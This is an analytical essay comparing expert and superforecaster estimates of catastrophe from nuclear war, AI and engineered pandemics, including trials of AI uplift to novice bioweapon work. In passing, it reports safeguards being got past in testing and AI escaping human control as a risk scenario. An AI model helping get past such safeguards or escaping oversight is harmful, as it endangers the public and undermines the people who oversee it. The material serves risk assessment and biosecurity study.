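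Clancy's second reason is that some people seem to be pessimistic about everything. The third of participants who were most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance of a catastrophe from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. Being worried about AI is not a reason to expect more natural catastrophes. Clancy argues that pessimists are more likely to become experts on catastrophe, while superforecasters who are too optimistic learn from their mistakes. This is a fairly good argument for lowering the most worried participants' figures, but a weaker one for preferring superforecasters as a group, because the median superforecaster and the median domain expert gave almost the same chance of extinction from natural causes, about 0.004%.

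The third reason was track record, though Clancy admitted there was little evidence about it. In one earlier project, experts had estimated the chance of biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. Their middle estimates added up to 2.75 attacks and their lowest to 1.23. Apparently one attack occurred. The 38 questions are a better test, and superforecasters had no general advantage on them.

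The experts gave the Olympiad result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, which is modest evidence for the experts' view of AI progress. The four AI results aren't independent, because they mostly reflect the fact that AI improved faster than people expected. Multiplying their ratios gives about 65, which would be strong evidence if they were independent, but the true figure is probably much closer to four. The results also don't directly show whether a very capable AI would kill anyone, so they don't prove the experts right about extinction.

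The superforecasters' conditional forecasts help to separate those two questions. Someone who thinks they expected powerful AI too late, but otherwise trusts them, could start from their 1% forecast for extinction by 2100 if powerful AI arrives by 2070. That is a third of the AI experts' 3%, but about 13 times the superforecasters' figure for nuclear weapons. The superforecasters' ranking of AI as the greatest extinction risk therefore looks fairly secure.

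The superforecasters' ranking of nuclear weapons first for catastrophe is much less secure, because doubling their 2.13% forecast for AI would put it above their 4% for nuclear weapons. The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out, and Astral Codex Ten notes that forecasts of an AI catastrophe on the website Metaculus then rose from 6% to 15% within about a year. The same proportional increase would raise the superforecasters' forecast for AI to about 5.3%. However, when the institute asked some participants again in May 2023, most of them hadn't changed their minds.

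The check helps very little in choosing between 0.01% and 1% for the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens. The higher figure comes from seven people who probably worried more than most of their colleagues, and the lower one from people without specialist knowledge who hadn't debated the question. An estimate between the two seems reasonable, but the tournament's results don't show where in that range it should fall.

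More questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%. The answers will show who forecasts well over eight years instead of three, and whether those people's views about extinction differ from everyone else's.

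## Expert panels of 2024 to 2026 on nuclear war and AI

The 2022 tournament included only about a dozen nuclear specialists, and it ended before ChatGPT came out. Researchers have since asked larger groups similar questions, usually about one threat at a time.

### Nuclear war by 2045

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045, the hundredth anniversary of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Each expert had at least five years' experience relevant to nuclear weapons policy, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the study with Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risk.

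| Group | Median | Middle half of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 110 experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| 41 superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| 401 members of the US public | 10% | 1% to 35% |

The experts' views varied more than the experts' median differed from the superforecasters' median. The more worried participants cited conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the weakening of arms control. The less worried ones said that deterrence had worked since 1945, and that killing 10 million people would take an extensive nuclear exchange aimed at major cities.

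It is hard to tell who is right. Participants also predicted the experts' median forecast, and the third of experts whose predictions were least accurate gave a median risk of 25%, compared with 2% for the most accurate third. That seems to favour the lower estimates, but experts who were better at predicting their colleagues' answers to shorter-term questions tended to give higher estimates of the risk. In 2005, 79 national security experts gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None happened, but this is a weak check on expert forecasts, because even if the 20% figure was correct, there was a four in five chance of no attack.

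The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) examines the disagreement more closely. In three workshops in 2024, 36 experts considered imaginary crises in 2029 that had each killed 25 people. They estimated the chance of each further step, from another 100 deaths to a nuclear attack on an American state. Their estimates varied enormously, largely because they disagreed about how wars escalate. Estimates varied even more in March 2022, when eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. The highest answer was four million times the lowest. Forecasters can learn from their mistakes by predicting hundreds of elections, but nuclear weapons have been used in only one war.

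### The conflicts and policies that mattered most

Williams and colleagues also asked participants how their forecasts would change if they knew that certain events would happen by 2030. The table gives medians, and "fighting" means more than 500 deaths in a year.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, experts | Chance, superforecasters | Risk multiplied by, experts | Risk multiplied by, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
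| Fighting between Russia and the United States | 5% | 1.8% | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Fighting between Russia and another NATO country | 10% | 5.5% | 3 | 1.9 |
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 19% | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Fighting between India and Pakistan | 20% | 6.5% | 1.4 | 1 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 30% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| A non-state group acquires nuclear weapons | 1% | 0.3% | 2 | 1.8 |

An event's importance depends on both its probability and its effect. Multiplying the two gives the chance that the event will have happened by 2030, given that a nuclear catastrophe happens by 2045:

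$$P(\text{event given catastrophe}) = P(\text{event}) \times \frac{P(\text{catastrophe given event})}{P(\text{catastrophe})}$$

The experts' medians give $0.25 \times 2.3$, or about 58%, for an invasion of Taiwan, but only about 16% for fighting between Russia and the United States. Yet when Williams and colleagues asked directly which rivalry was most likely to cause a catastrophe, participants put Russia and NATO first. An invasion could come before a catastrophe without causing it, and only 36 experts answered the question about Taiwan's effect, so the 58% shouldn't be taken literally. Still, it is a good reason to worry about a fairly likely war that doubles the risk as well as an unlikely one that triples it.

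The median participant wouldn't change their forecast after an accidental nuclear explosion. About 15% would lower it, because they thought the shock might push governments to make their weapons safer.

Participants' preferred policy was a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. The median expert thought it would cut the risk by 25%, and the median superforecaster by 15%. Their second choice was for every nuclear-armed state to review how its own systems might cause an accidental or mistaken launch. Experts thought these reviews would cut the risk by 20%, and superforecasters by 10%. Experts gave each policy only a 15% chance of adoption, but thought \$500 million of funding would raise that to 25% for the network and 30% for the reviews.

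The other general policies were a ratified ban on nuclear tests, an end to the production of material for bombs, limits on AI in nuclear command systems, and an end to the American president's sole authority to order a launch. About one expert in twelve thought ending sole authority would increase the risk, mainly by slowing the American response in a crisis. The median expert expected all six policies together to halve the risk. Twenty-five experts considered a successor to New START, which has since expired, and the median expert among them thought it would cut the risk by a fifth.

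Most participants were academics or think-tank researchers, and few were from Russia, China or the Koreas. The small number from these countries matters more for the judgments about policies than for the estimates of overall risk, because a communications network would depend on their governments agreeing to use it.

### AI catastrophe in a fast world and a slow one

The Forecasting Research Institute set up a panel on AI that answers new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the questions.

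The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents the panel's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Like the 2022 tournament, the survey defined a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Experts gave separate forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at intellectual and physical tasks.

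| Experts' median chance of an AI-related global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts expect rapid AI progress to make a catastrophe by 2050 or by 2100 five times as likely, and one by 2030 more than 12 times as likely. Even with rapid progress, they place about half of the century's risk after 2050, so they evidently weren't thinking only of a single dangerous moment when AI overtakes people.

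The AI specialists in the 2022 tournament gave a 12% chance by 2100 without assuming rapid progress. The newer panel gave a lower chance even for a scenario of rapid progress, which fits the suspicion that the tournament attracted unusually worried specialists.

Forecasters on both sides agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would reach the 10% threshold. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into protecting people.

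### How much of the total risk comes from AI

The experts also estimated the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100. Their median estimate in the rapid world was 15%, compared with 10% for AI alone. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated AI's share of each expert's total. The median share was 67% in the rapid world and roughly 30% in the slow one.

In the rapid world, 67% is also what anyone would get by dividing 10% by 15%. This needn't have happened, because the person with the median forecast for AI may not be the person with the median forecast for all causes. Three imaginary experts illustrate the problem:

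| | AI catastrophe | Catastrophe from any cause | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Second expert | 10% | 12% | 83% |
| Third expert | 12% | 30% | 40% |
| Median | 10% | 12% | 40% |

Dividing the two medians gives 83%, but the median expert attributes only 40% of the risk to AI. In a real example from the nuclear study, the median expert thought a communications network would cut the risk by 25%, which would be 1.25 percentage points of the median 5% risk, but the median of the experts' individual reductions was 0.85 points. The median of the individual shares is the better measure of what a typical expert believes about AI's share.

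In the rapid world, subtracting AI's 10% from the 15% total leaves a risk of about 5% from everything else. In the slow world, if AI's 2% makes up 30% of the total, the remainder is a little under 5%. This is weak evidence that the experts expect rapid AI progress to have little net effect on other dangers, because medians don't have to subtract neatly either.

Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without AI was hard to imagine. Those who gave it a small share rejected this and considered the main non-AI dangers substantial even without AI. The first argument seems to read the question too broadly. Computers will play a part in almost any future war without necessarily causing it. If experts count any catastrophe that involves AI, AI's share will rise as people use it more, even if the world gets no more dangerous.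 The institute says it asked about catastrophes "directly caused by AI", which should exclude a war in which AI merely helped with logistics.

Both of the panel's headline forecasts depend on how fast AI advances. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, experts in 2025 gave the rapid scenario 23% and the slow one 28%, which leaves 49% for a moderate one. Each figure is a forecast of the share of the panel that would choose that scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality, so it isn't quite a probability. Using the figures as rough weights, and assuming the moderate scenario's risk falls between those of the other two, gives about a 4% to 8% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. AI has advanced quickly since 2025, so the rapid scenario probably deserves more weight now.

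### Smaller harms, and some benefits

Forecasters thought a much smaller disaster was far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do \$100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. The forecasters mostly expected the cause to be AI errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Superforecasters are not usually more worried than experts, and their higher estimate here suggests that their low estimates of extinction risk don't come from a general belief that AI is safe.

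The panel also considered harms that a count of deaths would miss. Eight of the world's ten largest economies are democracies. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of them would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid, because AI would make surveillance, censorship and repression easier. Experts also expected Americans to report \$70 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if progress is rapid, and \$46 billion if it is slow.

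Governments may act before AI causes a catastrophe. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The suspension didn't count as a restriction on first release, because Anthropic had already released the models, but it is some evidence that governments can act quickly.

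In the next survey, the panel forecast some of AI's benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that experts expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. Saving that difference of 1.15 million lives every year for 50 years would add up to about 58 million. Rapid progress would also add eight percentage points to the chance of an event that kills at least 800 million people, which is an expected loss of at least 64 million lives. The two totals are close, but the comparison leaves out every other disease and any harm to future generations.

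### The MIT panel's lower threshold

Some much higher probabilities of "catastrophe" come from a panel run by the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 categories of AI risk, from discrimination to misaligned systems. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

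For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this once for a world that carries on as usual and again for one in which governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These were the five risks they rated most severe:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | 95% interval | With practical efforts |
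|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% |

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. But a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, a loss of more than \$100 billion, or a harm such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. MIT FutureTech told experts to use the highest level of severity if several kinds of harm were possible, so an event that killed nobody could be catastrophic. The one in eight chance for false information is much easier to believe under this definition than if a catastrophe had to mean a million deaths.

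A summary can easily omit the definition. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the panel's highest figures as a one-in-five risk of dangerous weapons or mass harm "that could kill millions". Deaths on that scale would meet the definition, but nobody can tell how much of the 21% the experts assigned to deaths and how much to financial or political damage.

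Combining the categories would also be a mistake. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be $1-0.9^{18}$, or about 85%. But Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding that a catastrophe is likely, because they didn't ask about the total risk and the individual risks are probably correlated. The categories also overlap, since an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

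The MIT percentages are means, whereas the other panels reported medians. If nine experts say 2% and one says 90%, the median is 2% but the mean is nearly 11%. Experts also rated only the risks they knew about, which may have raised the estimates. The results are most useful for comparing AI risks with one another or judging how much practical efforts might help. For example, the experts thought such efforts could cut the chance of misaligned AI causing a catastrophe from about 17% to 9%.

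### Putting the figures on one scale

Before comparing threats, we need to convert the forecasts to the same period. If a forecast gives a total risk $P$ over $n$ years, the equivalent constant yearly risk is

$$p = 1-(1-P)^{1/n}$$

The nuclear forecast covers about 21 years, so the experts' 5% becomes $1-0.95^{1/21}$, or about 0.24% a year. The AI forecasts for 2050 cover about 24.5 years. In a separate study, experts gave a baseline of 0.3% a year for an epidemic that people cause, by accident or on purpose.

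| Threat and group | Deaths required | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Human-caused epidemic, biology experts | More than 100,000 | 0.3% |
| Nuclear weapons, nuclear experts | More than 10 million | 0.24% |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | More than 10 million | 0.05% |
| AI with rapid progress, AI experts | More than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million | 0.21% |
| AI with slow progress, AI experts | More than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million | 0.04% |

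The last column is highest for epidemics, followed by nuclear war and then AI, but the death thresholds differ. To count, an AI catastrophe has to kill about 8,000 times as many people as an epidemic and 80 times as many as a nuclear war. Covid killed at least 70 times the number required for an epidemic. The MIT panel's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks would come to 4.6% a year, far above everything in the table, mostly because its threshold is much easier to reach.

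Adjusting for the thresholds requires knowing how quickly the risk falls as the number of deaths rises. Under Millett and Snyder-Beattie's power law for war, which has an exponent of 0.41, an event 80 times as deadly would be about a sixth as likely. That would lower the nuclear experts' 0.24% to 0.04%, well below the risk from AI in the rapid world. An exponent of 1 would instead lower it to 0.003%. The choice of exponent matters even more for the epidemic, where the adjustment covers a factor of 8,000 in deaths.

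Actual forecasts are a better guide than an assumed curve, but forecasts from different panels can be inconsistent. In 2022 the tournament's nuclear experts gave nuclear weapons a 3.4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2050, which Williams and colleagues convert to 0.12% a year. That is a plausible half of the 2024 experts' figure for 10 million deaths. The superforecasters' 2022 figure was 0.063% a year, higher than the 0.05% that superforecasters gave in 2024 for the much smaller disaster. Any war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, so no one could consistently hold both views. The difference must come from the people, the year or the way the researchers asked. If those can outweigh an 80-fold change in the threshold, small gaps between panels are very weak evidence of how the threats rank.

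With that warning, two comparisons at matching thresholds are possible. For the death of 10% of humanity, the estimated annual risk from AI is 0.21% in the rapid world and 0.04% in the slow world, compared with the tournament experts' 0.12% for nuclear weapons. Weighting the scenarios as before puts the AI risk between 0.08% and 0.16%, which is too close to the nuclear figure to rank either risk first.

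At 10 million deaths, the closest match for the nuclear study is a 2026 survey of 111 national security professionals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports that 40% of them saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause that many deaths by 2050. Their median estimate was therefore below 5%, while the nuclear experts gave 5% for a slightly shorter period. This suggests that nuclear war is somewhat more likely to kill that many people, but the nuclear estimate came from specialists and the AI estimate from a mixed group of officials, officers and academics. The same group would have to answer both questions to settle the order, even at this threshold.

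A war that killed 10 million people would still leave more than 99.8% of humanity alive. The ranking of risks at these thresholds therefore may not hold for extinction. The 2022 superforecasters thought extinction was far more likely to follow an AI catastrophe than a nuclear one.

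## How far AI raises the risk from biological and nuclear weapons

A pandemic that people start with AI help could count under biology, under AI or under both, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose the chances of a global catastrophe over the next century are:

- 3% from nuclear war
- 2% from AI that escapes human control
- 2% from a pandemic that people start without AI help
- 2% from a pandemic that people start with AI help

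| AI-assisted pandemics count under | Biology | Nuclear war | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| AI | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Both | 4% | 3% | 4% |

The total risk is about 9% in every row, although the last row adds up to 11% because AI-assisted pandemics appear in it twice. Biology can rank first and AI last, or the reverse, without any change in what people expect to happen.

Someone deciding what to prevent could instead ask how far the total would fall if one cause disappeared. Removing AI would eliminate the 2% from AI escaping control, along with any AI-assisted pandemics that the attackers couldn't have caused alone. If half of the AI-assisted pandemics are of that kind, the total would fall by 3 points. Removing engineered pathogens would lower it by 4 points. These reductions overlap, so they can't be used to divide the total into shares, but they are more useful for decisions.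 Nielsen's argument that even obedient AI is dangerous depends on how many catastrophes would happen only because of AI. Researchers use uplift experiments to try to measure a small part of that.

### Tests of knowledge and planning

AI does best on written tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties about experiments that had gone wrong. The UK AI Security Institute has a set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions, on which people with doctorates or similar experience score about 38%. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), models first passed that score in early 2024 and later beat it by up to 60%, which would be a score of about 61%.

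These results show that AI can supply the knowledge, but a novice might not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. Several teams have therefore compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed, but the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may favour the novices. The AI models often scored higher alone than the novices did with them, which suggests that the novices used them badly.

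The UK AI Security Institute compared how well non-experts could write instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible set were 4.7 times as high with AI as with the internet alone. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes this as making success almost five times more likely, but multiplying the odds by 4.7 multiplies the probability by about as much only when success is rare. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives a success rate of 54%, which is 2.7 times as high.

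*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Amazon covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some participants wrote attack plans with an unreleased AI model and others with a search engine, and experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. The AI-assisted plans sometimes contained instructions as good as an expert teacher's, but the team confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. An earlier RAND trial, which used models from summer 2023, found no significant difference between biological attack plans written with and without AI, but it had only 15 teams and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

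The results are more relevant to terrorism than to extinction, because the aim in the Amazon scenarios was 100 or more casualties and a radiological weapon has no obvious way to threaten humanity's survival.

### The laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with physical laboratory work. The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in summer 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

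Participants worked alone on five tasks. The three core tasks stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five people without it (6.6%).

A difference of one person is far too small to show whether AI helped or hindered. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

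There were some signs that AI helped with the smaller steps. In keeping human cells alive, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The share of people who reached a given stage was higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

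Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to hide from the police. It was harder in others, because participants could work only four hours a day for eight weeks, and many had little practice at getting good answers from AI.

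The models have also improved since then. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports on a new analysis of the participants' notes and conversations by SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and RAND. The analysis showed that the AI had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes. In one task, 56 people in the AI group had seemed to complete a step done entirely on a computer, but only 29 of them had used an approach that could have worked. Only 12 went on to succeed, but a lack of manual skill may explain fewer of the failures than it first seemed to. The success rate for the manual part may have been as high as 41%, instead of 21%.

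SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue more broadly in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity specialists rely too heavily on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. The new analysis gives them some support, but most people who had a workable approach still failed at that task. Finding out how many novices would succeed with a 2026 model would take another trial. Transformer reports that the UK AI Security Institute's internal studies found novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had AI, but without a comparison group's success rate, we can't tell how much AI helped.

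Attackers other than novices may also deserve more attention. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of attacker. A lone attacker gains mostly information but still has to do the physical work. An organised group can pool its members' skills and equipment, so the same information is more useful to it. Insiders can bypass checks on laboratory access. A state programme probably gains the least in relative terms because it already has experts, but even a modest improvement there could matter more than a large one for an amateur.

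In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases of scientists using Claude for research that could have supported weapons development (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). Anthropic blocked them. These cases are evidence that people want this kind of help, but not of how much it adds to what a scientist could do without AI.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Estimating how much these test results affect the risk of an actual epidemic requires judgment. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the chance that people would cause, by accident or attack, an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. Participants gave a baseline forecast and then revised it for 13 hypothetical levels of AI ability.

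| What the experts assumed | Median risk for the year |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving problems with experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with strong safeguards | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' answers were similar. If the annual risk stays constant, 0.3% a year comes to about 3% over a decade, and 1.5% a year to about 14%. This study counts an AI-assisted epidemic as human-caused, so the whole increase falls under biological risk. Someone measuring AI's effect could just as reasonably count it as risk from AI.

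Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, o3 had already matched them by April 2025. Models had probably also reached another of the listed abilities, doing well on long written questions about biological threats. But nobody has shown that AI enables half, or even a tenth, of non-experts to make influenza, and the laboratory trial gives no sign that mid-2025 models could.

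Taken literally, the table implies that the risk is now about 1.5% a year, but a later survey makes that doubtful. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 forecasters who didn't yet know the results of the laboratory trial. By then, o3 had matched the virologists. The median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the definition had become slightly broader and included outbreaks that did \$1 trillion in damage. The two surveys questioned different people, so the comparison is loose. Still, if passing the virology test multiplied the risk by five, the second group should have started from a much higher figure. The first group may have assumed that an AI able to pass the test would also help greatly in a laboratory.

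The forecasters' median prediction was that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. The virologists among them were furthest from the actual results, predicting 40% and 30%. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues also asked how a more worrying result would change the forecast. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median forecast would be 0.7% a year. If half of participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. So these forecasters think a fivefold rise in laboratory skill would only about double the risk, presumably because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and secrecy. They expected just 7% of an AI group to succeed in 2026 and 11% in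 2030. Forecasters have often underestimated AI, but in this case they had just overestimated it, so it isn't obvious whether those figures are likely to be too low or too high.

Going by the median forecasts, safeguards would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 points that AI adds to the risk, or about nine-tenths. The forecasters were assuming that companies keep the leading models private and make them hard to misuse, and that the law requires companies selling synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The real protections are weaker. The UK AI Security Institute found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, although experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as those of another model released six months earlier. The institute also estimated that freely available models were only four to eight months behind the private ones. In the experiment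 by Zhang and colleagues, about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information. Gounder points to gaps in the American rules on both AI and DNA screening.

### A model of lone attackers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, breaks one kind of attack into steps. The attackers are individuals or groups of up to five people with no organisation behind them, and an epidemic means more than 10,000 deaths within three years. For each group of people, the yearly risk is

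$$\text{risk} = A \times L \times S \times R \times E$$

where $A$ is the number of people, $L$ the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, $S$ the share of those who wouldn't be stopped, $R$ the share of the remainder who would try in a given year, and $E$ the chance that an attempt becomes an epidemic. Righetti's scenario supposes that AI can coach people both in laboratory work and in planning.

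| | Biologists with doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus, without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make a virus, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Wouldn't be stopped | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try each year, without AI | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try each year, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |
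| Attempt becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| **Yearly risk without AI** | 0.12% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| **Yearly risk with AI** | 0.24% | 0.87% | 0.26% |

(Righetti's summary labels the 67% and 33% as the people who would be caught or stopped, but the totals come out roughly right only if these are the people who wouldn't be.)

The last two rows come from multiplying the inputs, and they add up to 0.17% without AI and 1.4% with it. Righetti's figures are lower, at 0.15% and about 1.0%, because they are medians from simulations in which every input varies. The 90% ranges are very wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and from 0.15% to 13% with it. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

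Most of the increase comes from more people having the laboratory skill to make a virus. Changing only the shares of people who could make one raises the total from 0.17% to 0.81%, while changing only the shares who would try raises it to 0.23%. Without AI, biologists with doctorates account for about 70% of the risk, although they are by far the smallest group. With AI, science and engineering graduates account for more than 60%, because an extra 10% of 20 million people is 2 million.

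The share of able people who would attack matters just as much for the size of the risk, with or without AI. If one in a million would try each year, instead of one in several million, every estimate of the risk would rise in proportion. There are too few past cases to estimate this share well. The risk also rises in proportion to the chance that an attempt becomes an epidemic, but Righetti's range for that chance is narrower, from 10% to 40%.

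The model depends on an ability that AI may not have yet. Righetti's test for the laboratory coach is whether, in a randomised trial, AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. The 2025 trial, which Righetti helped to run, used easier tasks, and the group with AI did slightly worse than the group without it. Even at the top of the confidence interval, AI would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%, barely enough to meet the 10% threshold. A trial with current AI models could have a very different result.

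In Righetti's central case, an epidemic kills about 2.5 million people, far fewer than Covid. AI raises expected deaths from about 2,000 a year to 14,000, and to 50,000 if it can also help people discover new viruses. These losses would be terrible but far short of extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie guessed that one pandemic in 10,000 from risky research might end in existential catastrophe. Applying that ratio to a 1% yearly risk gives about 0.01% per century, roughly 300 times lower than Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics. The ratio could easily be wrong, but it would have to be many times too low for lone attackers to account for much of Ord's figure.

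Most of any extinction risk from biology would therefore have to come from people with more resources or from much more dangerous organisms, both of which Righetti deliberately left out of the model. AI might affect these too. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI agents can now do some biological design work themselves, and that experts can use them to try many more designs than before. Trials with novices don't measure this effect, which may matter more for survival than help to novices does, since a state or a skilled group already has the laboratory that a novice lacks.

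### AI and nuclear decisions

AI is less likely to spread nuclear weapons in the same way. In the Amazon trial, the team found no material improvement in novices' nuclear plans with AI help, and even someone with good advice would still need plutonium or enriched uranium. The greater concern is how the nine states that have these weapons will use AI in deciding whether to fire them.

In 1979, American officers recognised a false missile warning by checking the raw sensor data. AI might speed up such checks and give leaders more time to think, but it might also make a false warning look more convincing or encourage a government to skip the check. Real attacks are so rare that even a very good warning system would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system never misses an attack, attacks come once in 1,000 years, and the system gives a false alarm every ten years. There would be 100 false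 alarms for each real one, so about 99% of alarms would be false. If AI halved the number of false alarms, about 98% would still be false. That improvement would be welcome, but it would be very dangerous if it persuaded leaders to trust the next alarm.

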